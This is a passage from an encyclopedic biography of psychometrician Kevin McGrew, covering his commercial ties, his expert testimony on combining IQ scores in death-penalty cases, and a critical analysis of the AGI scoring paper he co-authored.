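He made a similar argument in a keynote at Gonzaga University in 2023. Hahn (2023) reports in *School of Education's Assessment Conference Focuses on Cognition* that a graduate student there recalled him urging psychologists to develop "nuanced interventions, rather than relying on one score". The university gave him its Alan S. Kaufman Excellence in Assessment Award, named after the psychologist whose book had drawn him to test interpretation over forty years earlier. His other honours include a faculty award in 1991, a place in a ranking of research contributors for 1987 to 1995, and a distinguished alumni award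 from the University of Minnesota's College of Education and Human Development in 2016.

### Royalties and the metronome

McGrew had a royalty interest in the WJ III and still receives royalties on sales of the WJ IV. He has none in the WJ V, because the publisher switched to paying authors for their work before publication. He disclosed this when he posted the review, and acknowledged that his reputation and long history with the tests still give him a conflict of interest. His 2023 articles on CHC theory use data from tests that paid him royalties. The publisher owns that data, so he could not share it.

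His other commercial tie is to Interactive Metronome, a company that sells timing training. The user claps or taps along with a computer-generated beat and gets feedback on how early or late each movement was. Kaufman introduced McGrew in 2012 as Interactive Metronome's research and science director, and APA Division 16 describes him as the company's research consultant. MindHub is a partnership between the company and his institute.

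MindHub's *Books & Select Journal Articles* includes a 2007 study by Gordon Taub, McGrew and Timothy Keith of the metronome training. They tested 86 students' reading before and after four weeks in which one group did the training and a control group received no treatment. The trained group ended with significantly higher scores on some of the reading measures. But students may improve just because they get special attention, and an untreated control group cannot rule this out. A comparison with another computer activity would have been much more informative. The three researchers also published a study of mathematics in 2015.

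McGrew has since been cautious about similar training. In the network study, he and his co-authors wrote that such training can improve performance on tasks like the ones people practise, but that nobody has shown wider benefits well enough to justify widespread use. They told readers not to take their results as an endorsement of brain training.

### Several IQ scores for one defendant

A few IQ points can help decide whether a state may execute someone. The Supreme Court ruled in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) that executing people with intellectual disability is unconstitutional, but left the states to determine who qualifies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains. McGrew has given written declarations and testimony as an expert in such death penalty cases since 2009. He draws on his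 early research on adaptive behaviour and his knowledge of IQ tests.

Defendants often have several scores from different decades that don't match. Examiners make mistakes, batteries differ in content, and people do better on some days than on others. Old norms also inflate scores, because average performance rose by about three IQ points per decade during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). A score of 74 on a test with ten-year-old norms might correspond to 71 on current ones. Practice can raise scores too. McGrew posted a study of 203 people who gained about 10 IQ points each time they repeated a set of tests.

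An Alabama court convicted Joseph Smith of murder in 1998. According to Justice Sotomayor's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), his five IQ scores were 75 and 74 at school, 72 in 1998, and later 74 and 78 on tests given by experts for the state and the defence. A finding of intellectual disability in Alabama requires proof of an IQ of 70 or below, significant deficits in adaptive behaviour, and onset before the age of 18.

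Schneider, Reynolds, McGrew and Salekin took up the problem of combining scores in a 2026 article, "Life-and-death psychometrics". The standard tool is a composite, which extends the formula from the cross-battery example to any number of tests. For k tests with an average correlation of r, it is:

composite = 100 + (sum of scores − 100k) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Smith's five scores add up to 373. If full IQ tests correlate at 0.85, his composite is 100 − 127/√22, or about 73. This is lower than his average of 74.6 for the same reason that the child's two scores of 80 combined to 76. If the tests measure the same ability and differ only by chance, the composite's reliability is 5 × 0.85/(1 + 4 × 0.85) ≈ 0.97. Its standard error is then 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or just under 3 points, and its 95% range is roughly 67 to 78. Even with five tests, Smith could be on either side of 70, and this calculation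 doesn't correct for old norms or practice.

Alabama suggested several ways of combining the scores, including the median (74), the average and the highest score (78), each of which puts Smith above 70. The federal trial court instead called his intellectual functioning a "close case" and considered the evidence on his adaptive behaviour, including school records and family testimony. It found that he was intellectually disabled, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

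The state's expert had also used the pattern of Smith's scores, arguing that the uneven subtest results pointed to a learning disability instead of an intellectual disability. McGrew recommends that schools pay attention to score patterns, but in a capital case doing so can help the prosecution.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores. McGrew (2025) drew attention to the case on his death penalty blog that September. JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025) reported that at the argument on 10 December 2025, the justices questioned the lawyers for two hours about multiple scores and adaptive functioning. On 21 May 2026 they voted 5 to 4 to dismiss the case without answering the question. Dwyer's *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution* (2026) noted that this left the ruling in Smith's favour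 in place.

Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that all the parties agreed the Constitution does not prescribe a single formula, and that the lower courts had never examined the methods now proposed. States therefore remain free to choose among them, and two courts could assign different IQs, 73 and 78, to a defendant with Smith's five scores.

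## Co-author of "A Definition of AGI", 2025 to 2026

While Joseph Smith's five IQ scores were before the Supreme Court, McGrew co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, a proposal for scoring AI systems. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to give a vague and shifting term a measurable definition. Their AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes two earlier yardsticks for AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. The "coffee test", proposed years later, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a financial yardstick, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that one because a narrow technology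 such as the iPhone can earn billions. Their own definition covers mental abilities and excludes motor skills and touch, so it would not require a machine to grease a car or make coffee.

### McGrew's place among the authors

McGrew is listed 29th of the 33 authors, with his Institute for Applied Psychometrics as his affiliation. Most of the others are AI researchers. The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on the dangers of AI.

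There is no known account of how McGrew became a co-author of "A Definition of AGI". The paper doesn't state what each author contributed, and its acknowledgements only thank a few people for feedback. McGrew's blog posts from 30 November 2025 to 13 January 2026 don't mention the paper.

"A Definition of AGI" first cites five works for CHC theory, and McGrew wrote or co-wrote four of them: the 2009 editorial, the 2018 chapter with Schneider and two articles from 2023. The fifth is Carroll's book. Its diagram of the mind as a processor comes from a working paper by McGrew and Schneider, and one of its sample picture puzzles comes from the WJ III. But his co-authors could have taken all of this from the literature, so it doesn't show what McGrew himself contributed. "A Definition of AGI" also refers readers to Canivez and Youngstrom's critique of CHC theory.

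### Ten domains and their scores

The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points. An appendix lists the closest CHC ability for each domain. The table shows these abilities alongside the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Closest CHC broad ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Acquired knowledge (Gc), domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | 8 | 9 |
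| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Working memory capacity (Gwm) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning efficiency (Gl) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | 0 | 4 |
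| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs), reaction and decision speed (Gt) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In the first version of "A Definition of AGI", Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total score of 58%. They listed 5 points for working memory in their summary, but the detailed results added up to 4. Their website has the corrected total of 57%.

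The domains follow CHC theory closely, but the appendix lists no CHC counterpart for some of the abilities in them: theory of mind (working out what other people believe), planning, adapting to a rule that changes without warning, avoiding hallucinations, and speaking in a natural voice. Together these are worth 11 points, of which GPT-5 got 5.

Avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact, is worth 4 of the 10 retrieval points. One sample question is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. To earn the 4 points, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz, without searching the internet. The other 6 points are for fluency, which is mainly what retrieval tests for people measure. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations.

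"A Definition of AGI" gives 3 of its 10 visual points for making images and short videos. The paper acknowledges that this isn't directly equivalent to a human ability, since people usually need tools to produce a complicated picture, but includes it as a rough measure of imagination.

"A Definition of AGI" has no separate domain for emotional intelligence, which Schneider and McGrew included as a broad ability in 2018. It spreads social skills across its domains, with empathy under common sense, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning.

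### How a system earns points

A system earns most points by passing a threshold. In science, it can earn one of the two points with top marks in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. Top marks in two of the subjects earn both.

"A Definition of AGI" tests induction with two private sets of pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices, presented both as pictures and in words. In each form, a result at or above the 90th percentile of people earns two points, and a result between the 50th and the 90th earns one. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points.

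The tests of memory storage, on which neither model earned a point, are closer to everyday life. A tester might give the system a phone number, a limerick or an instruction such as "always use the Oxford comma". After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other activity, the tester checks in a new session whether the system remembers it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use some psychologists' tests, such as Raven's matrices, but many of their thresholds refer to benchmarks, which are sets of questions that AI researchers compiled for machines. Their description of the method as testing AI with "the gauntlet of cognitive batteries used to test people" is therefore only partly true. Some thresholds are also all-or-nothing. A system gets the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it exceeds 80% on each of five benchmarks, so it would get neither point if it scored 79% on one of them.

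A bigger difference from the Woodcock-Johnson is that the AGI Score has no norms. "A Definition of AGI" reports no sample of adults who took the whole set of tests, so nobody knows what a well-educated adult would score, though it would probably be well below 100%. Full marks require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, competition-level geometry and multivariate calculus, and few graduates can manage all three. McGrew and his co-authors concede that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" across every domain, rather than someone with a college degree.

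The score therefore doesn't quite measure whether a system meets the definition. A system could match the versatility and proficiency of a typical graduate in every domain and still score below 100%. The paper also omits the margins of error that a psychologist would expect with any IQ score.

### What the total depends on

Each domain counts for a tenth of the total, however broad or narrow it is, so the way psychologists classify abilities affects the result. The calculations below aren't in the paper, but they follow from its scores.

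Before Schneider and McGrew's revision, CHC theory treated memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability. GPT-5 has 0 points for storage and 4 for retrieval, which average 2. Merging them gives nine equal domains and a total of:

(57 − 4 + 2) / 90 ≈ 61%

GPT-4 would go from 27% to 28%. Another merger has the opposite effect. Carroll classified reading and writing under acquired knowledge, and GPT-5 has 10 and 9 points in these domains, which average 9.5. Merging them, while keeping the two memory domains apart, gives:

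(57 − 19 + 9.5) / 90 ≈ 53%

So GPT-5's score could be 53%, 57% or 61% depending on how psychologists sort human abilities, without any change in what GPT-5 can do.

Adding up the domain scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness, even though Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part. They admit the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

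*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative, which varies an exponent p in the averaging. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the domain scores as fractions of 1, the general form of such an average is:

AGIₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. Lower values of p penalise unevenness. At p = 0.5 GPT-5 scores 49%, and one more point for memory storage would raise that to 54%. As p approaches zero, so does GPT-5's score, because it scores zero in one domain. This fits the engine analogy better, but CHC theory gives no guidance on how to choose p.

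*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, separates CHC theory from the choices made in applying it. It credits "A Definition of AGI" with fixing the domains in advance, which stops anyone from narrowing the list later to suit a particular system. CHC theory is also older than the dispute about AGI. But McGrew and his co-authors chose the tests and weights specifically for AI, so the theory's independent origin doesn't justify those choices. The audit also notes that breadth in this definition means covering many domains, and that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

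GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its score of 57% does not show what AI can do at the end of 2026. No scores for newer models have been found, and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still quoted the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year is over, but nobody can check the prediction without new scores.

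### From people to machines

CHC theory describes differences among people. Factor analysis can't detect a capacity that everyone has to the same degree, and the pattern it finds in people might not exist in machines.

If a language model's result on every test depended only on the computing power used to train it, all the tests would correlate perfectly across models, and factor analysis would find a single general factor and no broad abilities. Real models may be partly like this. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and by Richard Ren and colleagues, which found that the capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the correlations among language models' capabilities indicate general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has learned. Testing two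 models cannot settle this, because factor analysis needs results from many.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the objection. Fluid reasoning strongly predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests, but they say this need not hold for AI. They therefore weight every domain equally, because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. That is a sensible reason not to favour reasoning, but equal weighting is also a choice, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

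How much the objection matters depends on what the scores are for. If they are a checklist of things an educated adult can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, the ten domains don't have to match anything inside an AI system. But "A Definition of AGI" also reads low scores as deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery". That requires evidence about how the system works, which the paper has for memory but not for every domain. GPT-5 retained nothing between sessions because conversations didn't change anything in it. But its 3 points for speed mostly reflect slow handling of images and sound, which has little to do with what a timed test measures in a person.

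Critics on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, have objected to the human-centred boundaries between the domains. Memory is one example. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and users often paste in earlier conversations or whole documents. "A Definition of AGI" counts this as working memory and calls its use in place of long-term storage a "capability contortion", arguing that it is inefficient and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

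They have a point, since a person with amnesia who keeps a good diary still has amnesia. But a developer can build the equivalent of a diary into an AI system. The rules for testing memory storage forbid external tools, such as internet search, but don't settle whether a file of notes that the system keeps for itself is a tool or part of the system. Two testers could therefore give the same system very different storage scores.

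The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to AI researchers borrowing from intelligence testing because of its history, which includes eugenics and racial discrimination. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss that history, but they concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and they label some as US-centric. One sample question on popular culture plays the opening of "White Christmas" and asks for the next word. In a January 2026 blog post, McGrew praised a video for covering the "historical bad uses of IQ tests", and he listed discrimination and the eugenics movement among them. The worst of those uses involved ranking groups of people, which the AGI Score doesn't do. But the score shares the cultural problem of IQ tests, because its standard for a well-educated adult is largely American.

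According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers until recently argued about general intelligence in machines largely without reference to research on human intelligence, although psychologists already had a definition. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, the responses divided along much the same lines as the psychologists' dispute over g.

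### McGrew's own statements about AI

McGrew's clearest public comment on AI is a blog post of 8 December 2025, in which he recommends an article by the psychologist John Mayer on how using AI may change human personality. Mayer suggests that people who rely on AI for work may lose cognitive skills, and that those who rely on it as a social coach may lose social skills. McGrew described himself as "relatively new to the fast-moving AI movement" and wrote that he was interested in which abilities, especially CHC abilities, might become "skilled" or "deskilled" as people rely more on AI.

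This reverses the question in the AGI paper, and there is little evidence on it so far. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) review that evidence in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. In one experiment, 54 adults wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting their own essays immediately afterwards, and brain recordings showed weaker connectivity during the task. Neither result shows a lasting loss of ability.

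Jolakoski and colleagues then reduce the AGI paper's ten domains to two, fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, and model how AI might affect each over many years. In their model, fluid reasoning helps people build knowledge. If AI weakens that contribution enough, the stable state in which people keep both abilities disappears. They present this decline as a hypothesis and do not claim it is under way.

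Two days after recommending Mayer's article, McGrew shared, without comment, a guide to AI tools for reviewing research literature. Of the initial 282 tools, seven met the guide's standards for transparency and accessibility.

McGrew has no known statements on the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. "A Definition of AGI" defines several dangerous kinds of AI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Recursive AI", which could carry out AI research without human help. All 33 authors, including McGrew, share responsibility for these definitions, and nothing in the paper shows which ones he helped write.
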